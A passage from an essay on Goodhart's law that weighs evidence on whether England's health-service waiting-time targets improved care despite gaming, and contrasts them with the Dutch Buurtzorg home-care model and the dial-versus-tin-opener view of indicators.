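It also distinguishes mistakes by when they arose. The belief may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed later, or the decision-maker's action may have upset a relationship that would otherwise have held. Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causes or a lack of computing power. The apparent conflict with Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example is partly a matter of wording, because in Mateusz's scheme the builder has failed to account for the windmills' effect on the wind.

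The rival scheme suggests a sensible order of work, since an analyst must know which things are connected before estimating the shape of an effect. It is less useful for deciding whom to hold responsible, because it groups a provider that starts to game the score with an environment that changes by itself. Both count as changes after the payer learned the relationship. The payer needs to tell them apart because the provider will also respond to the repair.

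### Do flawed targets still improve care?

A metric can fail in several of these ways and still do more good than harm. The English health service is a good test because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no system like the one England introduced in 2001. The government published star ratings for English health organisations, and managers of those that did badly risked losing their jobs.

Bevan and Hood, who called the English approach "targets and terror", report large improvements. The share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as having waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, says there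 is "no doubt" that the approach worked on waiting times.

The targets also did serious damage. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Some ambulances queued outside emergency departments because the four-hour clock started only when the patient went in. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures, and Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the overall improvement was real.

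Later evaluations were more favourable. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland and found that the targets shortened waits without evident harm to less closely monitored care. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that emergency department waits bunched at four hours and that hospital admissions rose. But they also estimated that, among affected patients, the target shortened waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths by 14%. If that estimate is right, the target saved lives even though it distorted doctors' decisions.

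Opponents of targets worry about their effect on staff. Bevan and Hood fear that honest providers learn that honesty costs them money and start gaming the targets too. According to National Health Executive, the health-data company Dr Foster says in a report that performance measures in the English health service encourage gaming and weaken professional motivation. But Dr Foster also credits hospital data with helping to expose poor care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust.

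Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation founded in 2006, is the best-known alternative. Teams of up to about a dozen nurses plan their own rounds, agree with each client what help is needed, and encourage the client, family and neighbours to do what they can. A 2015 comparison by the consultancy KPMG found that Buurtzorg used fewer hours of home care per client than other Dutch providers. But its total cost per client, including nursing-home, doctor and hospital costs, was about average.

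The comparison was observational, so Buurtzorg may have attracted unusually capable nurses or clients with more help from their families. Buurtzorg's nurses still record clients' problems and progress in a standard form, and teams can compare their productivity, but they use these figures mainly to guide their own work.

Professional judgement can fail without anyone meaning harm. In the 1990s a Bristol hospital had very high death rates in children's heart surgery, and Bevan and Hood note that it made no attempt to hide them. The official inquiry didn't blame bad or uncaring people, but the staff's good intentions weren't enough to stop the operations.

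Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials and those that work like tin openers. A payer can read performance directly from a dial, but a tin opener only gives it a reason to investigate. Waiting time is close to a dial, because nearly every patient wants a shorter wait and can say how long it was. Targets are therefore more likely to work for waiting times than for home care visits, where the right number of minutes depends on the person. A strict minutes target would count against Buurtzorg for providing fewer hours of care, even where its nurses had taught a client to put on her own stockings.
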